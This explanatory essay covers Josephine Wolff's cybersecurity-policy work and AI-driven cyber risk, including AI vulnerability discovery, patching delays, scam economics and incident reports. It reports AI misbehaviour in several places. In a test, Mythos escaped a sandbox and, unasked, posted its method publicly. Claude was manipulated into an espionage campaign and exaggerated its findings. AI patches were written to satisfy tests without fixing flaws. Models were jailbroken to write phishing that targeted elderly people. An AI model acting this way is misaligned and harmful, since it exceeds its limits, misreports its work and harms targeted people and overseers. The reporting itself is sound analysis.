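# Josephine Wolff on AI-enabled cyber risk and the security of generative AI

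## Josephine Wolff's work and the security terms it uses

Josephine Wolff is a professor of cybersecurity policy at The Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University. She studies what computer break-ins cost, who pays for them, and how laws and insurance contracts change the behaviour of everyone involved. Since 2020 she has also written and spoken about artificial intelligence. Attackers and defenders can both use AI as a tool, and an AI system is itself software that someone can attack.

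The Fletcher School's profile, *Josephine Wolff*, lists her other current posts as associate dean for research and director of the Hitachi Center for Technology and International Affairs. She earned her first degree in mathematics at Princeton and her doctorate in engineering systems at MIT. She taught at the Rochester Institute of Technology before moving to Fletcher, where she has worked since 2019, according to Tufts University. She has also written for the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Slate and Wired. README, an online security magazine, collects her columns on its *Josephine Wolff* page. One is about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Another describes criminals who sell the same "exclusive" stolen data to several customers.

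### Where an attack can be stopped

Wolff's doctoral thesis, *Classes of defense for computer systems* (2015), already contained her main idea. A defender can try to keep attackers out of a system or to limit the harm they do once inside. Press coverage, lawsuits and policy proposals mostly concern the first kind of defence, and usually only one defender, the organisation whose network was breached. Wolff thought this far too narrow, since attackers normally have to go through many other companies' systems before they can get any money.

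In *You'll See This Message When It Is Too Late* (2018), Wolff applied the idea to a series of real breaches. According to Penguin Random House's page for the book, they took place between 2005 and 2015, and the motives were financial gain, espionage and the public humiliation of the victim.

The book opens with two contradictory views of security. The first compares defence to policing the Wild West, because attackers can strike anywhere and defenders have to guard everywhere. The second, from researchers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, describes an attack as a "kill chain" whose stages the attacker must complete in order, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Wolff thinks both views are right, but about different stages. Attackers have many ways into a computer system, so blocking one often just sends them to another, but they have far fewer ways to turn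 stolen data into cash.

Her model for this is a 2011 study of junk email by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues. They bought the pills, fake watches and pirated software that spammers advertised, and traced each sale from the first message to the card payment. Three banks settled 95% of the transactions. A spammer could replace a blocked computer easily, but opening an account at a new bank took days or weeks. The banks were therefore the best place to attack the spam business, and card networks such as Visa, which had nothing to do with email, were in the best position to do it.

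### The TJX breach

The book's fullest example is the theft of payment card data from TJX, the retail group that owns T.J. Maxx and Marshalls. Albert Gonzalez led the thieves. According to the U.S. Secret Service (2009), he and his partners drove around near large shops looking for weakly protected wireless networks, broke into those they found, and installed "sniffer" programs to capture data passing through. At the time, Gonzalez was a confidential informant for the Secret Service, which had arrested him in 2003 in another case.

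The thieves got in through the Wi-Fi at Marshalls stores in the Miami area, then used stolen employee passwords to reach TJX's corporate servers. Many of the older card numbers they found had expired, so they had to decrypt recent ones or capture new ones during live purchases. Gonzalez sold numbers through a dealer named Yastremskiy and sent out "cashers", who used counterfeit cards to withdraw money from cash machines. Couriers then carried the proceeds back to the United States.

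Counting everyone who had some control over a step in this sequence gives a longer list than the lawsuits did:

- TJX could have used stronger wireless encryption, walled off its card-processing servers and watched for large transfers of data leaving its network. Wolff accepts that nobody else could have kept the thieves away from the card data.
- Visa and the other card networks could see fraud across thousands of shops and trace it to one retailer. A card company's analysis of fraudulent charges is what exposed the breach. TJX had no view of the fraud and could not have noticed it.
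- The banks that issued the cards could cancel and replace them, which made the stolen numbers worthless. They also capped cash withdrawals, so a casher needed a suspicious number of cards. Police caught one man carrying eighty.
- Governments regulated large international transfers, which is why the gang had to bring its profits home in small amounts, through more people. One of those people later identified Gonzalez to the Secret Service.
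- Police and federal agents could arrest the gang, and in the end did, though it took years.

Gonzalez seems to have worried much more about the second and third of these than about TJX. In an online chat in March 2006, he told Yastremskiy that Visa would soon work out which of a hacked retailer's stores the card numbers came from and cancel the cards. So he planned to decrypt and sell one store's cards at a time.

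Officials were more critical of TJX. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, listed five bad practices, including weak passwords and sending card data unencrypted, and said that "taken together" they amounted to inadequate security. Canada's privacy commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, told CBS News that TJX had collected too much personal information and kept it too long. According to American Banker's *Wireless networks when merchants bleed data*, a forensic audit found that the company met only three of the twelve categories in the card industry's security standard.

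Wolff argues that the thieves could have got round each item on the FTC's list. With better Wi-Fi encryption, they could have guessed or stolen an employee's password, and a stronger password would have been no harder to use once stolen. This is plausible, but it is reasoning about what might have happened, and she acknowledges that there is little evidence on which security measures prevent breaches. The argument is also more convincing for one missing measure than for nine missing categories out of twelve. A company that had fixed all of them would have been slower and riskier to attack, and Gonzalez had other shops to choose from. The case does show that TJX was one of several parties able to reduce the damage, and that some of the others could see more of what was happening.

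Wolff argues that the breach is remembered as a story about bad Wi-Fi because the payment card industry worked to have it remembered that way. If the breach was TJX's mistake, TJX would have to pay for the losses. Chip cards led to another fight over who would pay. A chip produces a one-time code for each purchase, so a counterfeiter can't use a stolen database of past transactions. Everyone losing money to fraud had a reason to want chips, but retailers, banks and card networks fought over who would pay for the change. The eventual rules assigned the cost of a fraud to whichever side had failed to adopt the chip, so a bank that had not issued a chip card had to pay. Wolff thinks these rules had less to do with reducing fraud than with shifting its cost.

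### From flaw to patch

The Marshalls Wi-Fi also illustrates some basic security terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. This one was in WEP, the encryption that early Wi-Fi equipment used to keep outsiders from reading its traffic. In 2001 cryptographers published a finding that someone who recorded enough of a network's traffic could calculate the secret key. Programmers soon released free tools that automated the recording and calculation, so an attacker no longer needed to understand the cryptography. Such a tool is an *exploit*, meaning code or a method that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what its owner did not intend.

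The repair came in 2003 with a replacement called WPA, which much existing equipment could install as a software update. A software change that removes a vulnerability is a *patch*, and it protects only the systems that install it. The Marshalls store had not switched to WPA when Gonzalez's crew parked outside, so it was still exposed to a publicly known flaw.

Different people are responsible for these steps, and they have different reasons to hurry. The manufacturer writes the patch. The shop has to install it, perhaps replacing old tills and scanners that cannot run it, and if the shop delays, banks and cardholders bear much of the loss from the resulting fraud. Wolff points out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, shields makers of hardware and software from lawsuits over vulnerabilities in their products. However, the clause bars only suits under that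 Act. Congress reasoned that no company can find every flaw, and that the threat of being sued for each one would stop anyone from making software.

Defenders had years of warning about WEP, but they have none about a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that can be used before they have had time to patch it. The name refers to the number of days they have had to fix it. Whoever discovers such a flaw can use it, sell it, or report it to the manufacturer. Many companies try to encourage reporting with a *bug bounty*, a reward for outsiders who report vulnerabilities privately so that a patch can come out first.

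Many attacks need no vulnerability in the software. *Phishing* is sending a deceptive message to get someone to reveal information, send money or run harmful code. On 13 August 2012 an employee of the South Carolina Department of Revenue clicked a link in an email and unknowingly installed malicious software. Two weeks later someone logged in remotely with her username and password. The Journal of Accountancy reported the theft of 3.6 million Social Security numbers and 387,000 card numbers.

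The governor, Nikki Haley, blamed the federal tax agency for not requiring the state to encrypt its records. The tax agency pointed to another body's standards. Others blamed the lack of two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password. Wolff calls this the "single point of failure fallacy", the assumption that one missing defence would have stopped the whole attack. Encryption might not have helped, because tax officials need to read tax records and the thief was logged in as one of them.

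The South Carolina case also shows where the lesson of TJX stops applying. Unlike a bank card, which can be canceled in minutes, a Social Security number is hard to cancel, so a thief can wait for years before using it to file a false tax return or take out a loan. When thieves have many ways to profit and no need to hurry, the later stages of the crime no longer constrain them, and keeping them out matters more. The same is true of spies, who do not need to sell what they steal. Ben Smith reviewed *You'll See This Message When It Is Too Late* for a project that selects classic works on cybersecurity. He found no easy solutions in the book but thought its policy ideas were worth a public debate.

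### The insurance book

Wolff's second book, *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), tells the history of *cyber insurance*, which covers costs arising from breaches, ransomware and other computer incidents. She draws on court records, insurance policies and interviews with insurers and regulators. According to the summary on Penguin Random House's page for the book, she concludes that cyber insurance has not improved cybersecurity.

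getAbstract's digest of Wolff's book *Cyberinsurance Policy* starts the history of cyberinsurance in 1997, when Steve Haase put together a policy for online commerce with the insurer AIG. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, with 25% off for companies that had a security certificate. The discount rewarded companies for being careful, but Haase had no data on past losses to calculate how much that care was worth.

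Later disputes were about what a policy covered. In 2011 hackers got into Sony's PlayStation Network and exposed 77 million accounts. Customers sued, and Sony told them that it was a victim too, since perfect security does not exist. In a separate case with its insurer, Sony argued that it was at fault, because it wanted its general liability policy to cover the legal bills. The judge in the insurance case ruled that the policy did not cover the breach, and Sony settled with its customers for $15 million. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program suspected to be the work of the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The food company Mondelez claimed for its losses, but its insurer, Zurich, refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". No court had decided whether such an attack can be an act of war when the two companies entered settlement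 talks.

Wolff thinks insurance does active harm in the case of ransomware. According to SureShot Books' *Cyberinsurance Policy* page, she argues that insurers make paying ransoms normal, when security policy should aim to make ransomware unprofitable. For a company with locked files, paying may well be the cheapest option, and its insurer may agree if the alternative is covering weeks of lost business. But the payment gives the criminals money and a reason to attack someone else. Wolff would forbid insurers to pay ransoms. getAbstract reports that she would also have governments cover part of the cost of very large attacks and pool anonymous claims data so that insurers could estimate risks better.

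### Her work on AI

Both books ask who bears the loss from an attack and who could have prevented it, and in case after case these turn out to be different people. A party that can prevent a loss but will not have to pay for it has little reason to spend money on prevention. That is the question Wolff brings to AI, where the candidates include the company that trains a model, the business that uses it, the maker of the software it attacks, and the person it deceives. Her main public work on the subject includes:

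- 2020, written, sole author: Brookings' *How to improve cybersecurity for artificial intelligence*, a policy brief on protecting AI systems themselves.
- 9 September 2025, written, co-authored: *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, by Schwarcz and Wolff, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. Daniel Schwarcz is a professor of insurance law at the University of Minnesota.
- October 2025, written, co-authored: *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, also by Schwarcz and Wolff, a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Like the Lawfare article, it draws on a longer academic paper by the same pair.
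- 14 May 2026, spoken: the Center for Humane Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos Has Changed Cybersecurity Forever. What Now?*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention about an AI model that finds software vulnerabilities. The other guest was Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School.

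## How AI changes who can attack and who can defend

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. This ability came with the model's general skill at writing and reasoning about code, and Anthropic had not built the model as a hacking tool.

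Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

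Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, including some who might be less careful with it. It started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside organisations got access at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups, which look after code that anyone may read and reuse. It said it would release models this capable to ordinary users only once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

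The head start was short. By the time Wolff discussed Mythos on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in May, the host, Tristan Harris, could point to a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had got into the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. OpenAI had also announced a model nearly as capable.

### New attackers

Two days before the Mythos announcement, the Fletcher School publication EconoFact released *Managing AI Risks*, an interview in which Wolff (2026) said she saw little scientific evidence that an AI catastrophe was imminent. In May she still joked about her "extreme optimism", but she took the new model seriously and thought Anthropic was right to be careful about who got it.

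Wolff began by asking who gains most from an AI model that finds zero-days. China, Russia and a few other states already had the time, money and experts to find them, so a model that finds them faster changes less for those states than for people who could never find one at all. Security planning has long relied on a short list of countries that could carry out a given attack, and Wolff thinks that list will have to change.

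Neither of the others disputed this. Harris described typing a request in plain English and coming back within the hour to a working discovery, and he named Iran, criminal gangs and terrorists as likely users. Fred Heiding, the other guest, expected small states to find devastating attacks much easier to launch, at least for a while. The free tools for breaking early Wi-Fi also let amateurs carry out an attack, but those tools relied on a single published flaw, while Mythos finds unpublished ones.

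Newcomers' wider access to zero-days probably matters most for sabotage and spying. Thieves who get in with a zero-day still have to turn what they steal into cash, as Gonzalez's gang did, while someone who wants to switch off a power station has no such later stage.

### Whether defence can become as cheap as attack

Defenders can use the same tools, and Wolff's optimism rests on this. She hopes for a world in which finding and patching every zero-day is "the work of a few hours", no harder than exploiting one. Power grids and hospitals would then be secure by default, and very few attackers could get in. But she thinks countries are now heading the other way, with each planting malicious software in the others' infrastructure and counting on none of it being secure.

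This is a bigger departure from her first book than it may seem, because she had thought computer systems had too many entrances to guard well. A model that could find nearly all the software flaws would make guarding the entrances much more worthwhile, though it would help less with the other ways in. In the South Carolina case, for example, a fully patched server would still have accepted the stolen password.

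Her hope also depends on how far the models improve. If each year's model keeps finding flaws that last year's missed, whoever has the newest one keeps an advantage. Wolff said she did not know what would happen, but her instinct is that the models' abilities will rise steeply and then level off once they can find most flaws, so that everyone ends up with tools that find roughly the same ones.

The public numbers don't show whether AI models are still getting better at finding software flaws. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had counted 26,153 possible flaws in open-source software by early September. By 2 November, the count on Anthropic's dashboard had reached 37,966 (Anthropic, 2026). That doesn't look like a plateau, but Anthropic was also searching more software, and even a model that has stopped improving will find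 new flaws in code that nobody has searched before. A proper test would run successive models over the same code and count the new flaws each one finds.

Heiding had a different objection. Even if AI could find every flaw in today's software, he said, a year from now people will be running different software with new flaws. This alone does little to weaken Wolff's argument, since developers could run the same tools on new code before releasing it. But checking costs money because AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text. After the free credits, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Most people also ask a model for code that does a job without asking for it to be secure. Heiding would welcome a rule requiring developers to spend 20% of their tokens on security, but he doesn't expect one.

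The two disagree more about whether anyone will make developers use the tools than about what the tools can do. Wolff hopes insurers might require it.

### Code that nobody understands

Heiding also fears that people will stop understanding how their own infrastructure works. He thinks AI will soon write all the code, perhaps in its own programming languages, and find all the flaws in it. If the power then failed across Massachusetts, nobody would know how to restore it.

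Wolff replied that this is partly a familiar problem. Any big technology company that has existed for a decade has a lot of old code that nobody fully understands, and its engineers know only that changing any of it can break the rest. Heiding answered that people wrote that code, so in an emergency someone could work it out. That difference is real, but it shrinks as the original programmers retire and their languages fall out of use.

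Her stronger reply was that using opaque code is a choice. Nobody has to run the Massachusetts grid on software in a language no human has used, and she wants governments to decide deliberately whether to use such code. Heiding doubted that those making the choice would feel free to refuse. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and if AI-written code is far cheaper to produce and maintain, some will feel they can't afford to turn it down.

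Wolff's own question about who bears the loss partly supports Heiding. A power company that switches to cheap, opaque code keeps the savings, while its customers bear much of the loss from a blackout. A society can still choose otherwise, as she says, but somebody would have to impose that choice on companies with a reason to resist it.

### Who gets the tools

Harris objected that a few people at Anthropic had decided whom to protect and had picked American companies. Harris asked about people running old systems in the Philippines, Nigeria, or even Germany.

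Wolff answered that a few large software companies could cover much of the world's code. When Microsoft fixes Windows, the fix also reaches users in Manila and Lagos. She said only that Anthropic's selection might be a sensible first step, not that it had chosen the right companies or the right number of them. The partners' early results support her. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Microsoft expected its own batches of patches to keep growing for some time.

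This answer works for widely sold software that its maker still supports. It helps much less with a program that a Nigerian bank wrote for itself, or a machine too old to receive updates. Wolff accepts that the tools can even things up only if many people can get them. Access has widened since the interview. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the project expanded in June beyond its roughly 50 initial partners. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks.

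But they still have to apply to Anthropic. Harris called it a "racket" that the world should depend on about five companies for protection against flaws that their own models can find. Wolff saw this as a reason to support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. She also wondered whether AI companies would become more powerful than the big cloud companies are now. Heiding thought AI was in a category of its own and wanted the public to own some of it.

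Open-weight models are also Heiding's biggest worry on the attacking side. He expected Chinese ones to match Mythos within months, and no company monitors how people use a model they have downloaded. The bank in Lagos and the gang trying to rob it would get the same tool on the same day. Wolff was not sure it would be much worse for everyone to have similar abilities than for only a few people to have them. She said it would depend on whether people used them to secure their systems. The bank would also have to fix all its flaws quickly, because any one of them would be enough for the gang to get in.

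Wolff thinks the shared danger could push governments to cooperate. Harris wanted a hotline between Washington and Beijing for evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. His example was a test in which Anthropic's staff asked Mythos to escape from a sealed-off computer and email a researcher. It did so, then posted its method on public websites without being asked. Wolff liked the hotline idea, though she remembered something like it from 10 or 15 years ago. She pointed out that countries run much of the same software on the same devices, so they would gain from working closely with the companies that make them. Agreements could also make restraint possible. The United States will never give up using AI to develop biological weapons if it thinks China is pursuing them, but the two countries might agree to give this up together.

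She did not discuss governments' own use of zero-days. Harris mentioned the National Security Agency's old phrase "nobody but us", for abilities it believed no other country had. An agency that helps to patch every flaw loses the ones it uses to enter its rivals' networks, so some agencies will not want to help. But much of the patching can go ahead without a treaty. Microsoft, for example, can fix Windows on its own, and the fix works equally well in rival countries.

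### From a report to an installed patch

Patching may take longer than hours, because finding a flaw is only the first of several steps and people do most of the later ones. Project Glasswing provides an unusually good record of this process because Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software.

| Step | Who does it | Total by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
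| Find a possible flaw | Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reproduce it and decide whether it is real | Six outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed |
| Report it to the software's maintainers | The firms, or Anthropic directly | 5,087 |
| Reply to the report | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Write and release a patch | Maintainers | 629 |
| Install the patch | Everyone who runs the software | Unknown |

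The first delay is the human review of possible flaws before Anthropic reports them to maintainers. The outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them, and Anthropic calls this review the step that limits the whole process. It sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings.

Critics have used a lower figure for the patches than Anthropic's total of 629. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. By this count, about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix, compared with about 12% using Anthropic's total. Poireault (2026) covered VulnCheck's count for Infosecurity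 Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger keeps a flaw's details secret until the end of its disclosure window, the time maintainers get to fix it before the public hears about it. A recently patched flaw may therefore still appear in the ledger as merely reported. This could explain why the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's total rose from 421 to 629. Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, noticed the mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping.

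Even 12% is far from what Wolff hoped for, and the number of unpatched flaws is growing. Anthropic's totals from 22 May, preserved by Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, were 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Between then and November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day on average and patched about three. The number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled, to nearly 4,500.

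These totals leave out the companies that probably come closest to what Wolff has in mind. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's ledger doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products. Such companies have paid security staff and can send updates straight to their customers, while an open-source project may have a few volunteers with other jobs.

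For each report, those volunteers have to work out whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and whether somebody has already reported it. They often disagree with the model's assessment. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity found that, among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

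Few of the patches that AI models wrote in a study at the password company 1Password succeeded, though patching is where AI might be expected to save the most time. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities, sometimes in one attempt and sometimes with a checking tool to guide them. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and broke nothing else. Some patches blocked one route to the flaw and left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

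The researchers chose complicated flaws, so AI may be better at patching simpler ones, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, the result shows why a maintainer can't accept an AI-written patch without reading it. A bad patch can be worse than a late one because people who install it believe they are safe.

Attackers can compare the old code with the patched code to find the flaw, so releasing even a good patch puts everyone who has not updated in more danger than before. For a component like FFmpeg, which is built into many other programs, the makers of those programs first have to release their own updates. Each organisation then has to check that the update doesn't break anything and install it, which may mean stopping a machine it would rather keep running. Anthropic warns that its count of released patches does not reliably show how widely people have installed them. The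 Marshalls store in the TJX case had been slow at this stage.

Heiding wants every company to be able to patch a known vulnerability within 24 hours, an idea he credits to Jason Clinton at Anthropic. That would help a great deal with installation, but companies can't install a patch until one exists. In October, when Anthropic opened its models to more defenders, security experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the real bottleneck. Wolff advised ordinary listeners to install updates promptly, the one step they control, even when they want to tell the computer to wait. She called her own advice irritating.

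## Fraud, hype and the evidence of greater harm

Wolff thinks AI already plays a larger part in attacks, "especially in the scam world", and expects it to do a lot of damage. The Center for Humane Technology released its interview with her in May, five weeks after the public learned of Mythos Preview. She had seen nothing in that time that looked to her like a worse threat or a bigger loss than earlier attacks. She said she did not know whether losses would eventually become exponentially larger.

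She also said that Anthropic had "definitely hyped some things unnecessarily", though she didn't say which. Harris had asked about critics who dismissed Mythos as marketing for investors. Heiding told him to look at the vulnerabilities it had found, many of which could cause serious damage. That is a good answer about what the model can do, but discussions of AI and hacking tend to run four claims together, and each needs its own evidence:

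- **AI can do something in a test.** A laboratory demonstration is enough, and so is a list of real flaws that a model found.
- **Attackers use it.** This takes a real case, usually from the company or investigator that caught them.
- **It makes attacks succeed more often.** Someone has to compare attacks that use AI with similar ones that don't.
- **Total losses rise because of it.** This takes loss figures from before and after, and a way to separate AI from everything else that changed.

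Wolff took the calm after the Mythos announcement as a sign that Anthropic's limited release was "not necessarily terrible". It may have been, but the same calm would have followed if the model were less dangerous than Anthropic said, and five weeks is a short time for a break-in to happen, be discovered and lead to a reported loss.

### Why AI makes scams cheaper

Her comment about scams was brief, and her magazine columns don't expand on it. Slate's *Recently by Josephine Wolff* and the page before it list 40 columns from September 2020 to October 2023, and none has AI phishing, voice cloning or deepfakes in its title. The closest is a 2020 column on whether fake phishing emails teach people to recognise real ones.

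In *The New Economics of Cybercrime*, an older article that Nextgov lists from her time at the Rochester Institute of Technology, Wolff argued that the most important recent change among digital thieves was in their business model and had little to do with their technical tools. AI is a technical tool, but it also changes the business of fraud, because labour is the main expense of many scams and AI can reduce it.

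Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of online crime, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). A stranger starts a conversation by text or on a dating app, moves it to a messaging service and introduces the victim to a group of supposed experts. The victim sees fake profits on a fake trading platform and sends more money. When they try to withdraw it, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. The gangs running these scams, mostly in Southeast Asia, force victims of human trafficking to carry them out. The FBI says AI lets scammers quickly produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

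Language used to be another obstacle. Lana Swartz, interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, says AI gives scammers better translations and helps them tailor messages to people with dementia or low reading levels. It can also invent a person with a face, a life story and years of social media posts who will pass most identity checks. Scammers have always researched their targets, as SAN's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* points out, but AI does this in a fraction of the time and can send hundreds of messages at once.

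A scammer profits from contacting someone if the chance of success, multiplied by the likely takings, is greater than the cost of trying. Mass emails rarely work, but they cost almost nothing to send. *Spear phishing*, which uses a message written for one person, works far more often, but writing each message used to take a criminal's time, so it made sense mainly against rich people and companies. If AI can write these messages for almost nothing, many more people become worth targeting. Total losses could then rise even if AI were no more persuasive than a skilled human scammer.

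### What the phishing experiments measured

Heiding had already tested this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues built a tool that gathered public information about a person, profiled them and wrote an email to suit the profile. They divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded how many in each clicked the link they received.

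| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, not personalised | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI matched the human experts at 54%, with no human effort per message. Most of the increase from 12% to 54% therefore probably comes from personalisation, so the comparison with the experts is the better test of AI itself. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

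The groups were small, averaging about 25 people, so the true rate for either kind of personalised email could easily be 15 or 20 points higher or lower. A victim who clicks also still has to enter a password or send money before a theft occurs. The models date from 2024, so the result is better evidence that AI had caught up with human experts by then than of what it can do now.

Heiding and Lermen followed this with *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025). They tried to get six leading models to write phishing messages despite their safeguards, and several complied almost every time with certain kinds of request. They then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for at least one. The study shows that ordinary commercial models would write messages that deceived some older people. It can't show whether AI fools them more often than a human scammer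 would, because the volunteers received no human-written emails for comparison. The study also used different messages and different people from the 2024 study, so the 11% doesn't show that AI phishing had become less effective.

### What the FBI's loss figures include

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364 of these, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

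| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses marked as AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks a company to send money. The romance and confidence figure includes calls in which a scammer clones the voice of a relative who seems to be in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams, less than 1% of reported losses to investment scams involving AI. Swartz made a similar point, saying that voice cloning gets the headlines.

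None of this isolates the effect of AI. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, treats "AI related" as an extra label that people can add only after choosing another type of crime, and uses it only for tracking. The label depends on what victims notice, and the FBI itself says that many don't realise how far AI was involved. Only 803 of 191,561 phishing complaints have the label, fewer than one in 200. That share probably understates how often scammers use AI to write emails, because readers can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written email. Some people probably also add the label wrongly. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" platform might add it even if the scammers used no AI.

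There is no trend either, because the FBI didn't record the label before 2025. Total losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. They then rose to $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. In percentage terms, losses grew faster before chatbots were common than afterwards. AI may still have added to losses, and growth might have slowed more without it, but the totals show no obvious jump after ChatGPT's release.

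Losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if every loss marked as AI-related was new and would not have happened without AI, those losses would account for only about a fifth of the increase. Undercounting could make the true share much larger, but it is impossible to tell from these figures. Wolff's comment that AI is already playing a larger part in scams is well supported if it means that scammers are using AI more, but the evidence that AI has raised total losses is much weaker.

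### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case of AI in a real break-in came before Mythos. QOSHE's *The age of AI-run cyberattacks has begun* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a large espionage operation by a group it called GTG-1002. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into doing most of the work. Turkel (2025), in *The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI*, put Claude Code's share at 80% to 90% of the tactical operations, from reconnaissance to extracting data. Anthropic said it had high confidence that China was behind the operation.

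In its report that November, Anthropic said the group had tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, exaggerating what it had found and sometimes claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

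Senator Chris Murphy reacted quickly, writing that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation immediately became a national priority, as quoted in Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence were manipulating him.

Security researchers had more specific objections, several of which Dan Goodin collected for Ars Technica in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Most of the targets had kept the attackers out, and the attackers used freely available hacking tools that defenders already knew. Some researchers compared Claude to older software that automates parts of an attack and helps hackers without making them much more dangerous. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers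 could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same intruders.

The complaint about the missing traces is fair, since outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's word, and a company selling AI can benefit from a story about how powerful its AI is. Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations, so the low success rate proves less than the critics suggested, and the case can't show that AI makes attacks succeed more often. The 80% to 90% figure measures how much labour the attackers saved. As with scams, attackers can make more attempts when each one takes less work.

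Later commentary was calmer. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) argued that everyone should have expected attackers to automate, and that the notable part was Anthropic's use of AI to catch them. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Anthropic itself was struck by how quickly attackers had begun using these abilities at scale. In August 2024, experts predicted that generative AI would be involved in 17% of cyberattacks and data leaks by 2027. This forecast is hard to use even if it comes true, because "involved" could cover both an operation like this one and a criminal using a chatbot to correct spelling.

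### What has happened since May

Two events in July weaken Wolff's claim in May that nothing in the wild looks like a worse threat. The security firm Sysdig described what it believes is the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. According to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026), nobody typed commands or directed individual steps once the attack was under way. In 2025, Claude's human operators still approved the important steps.

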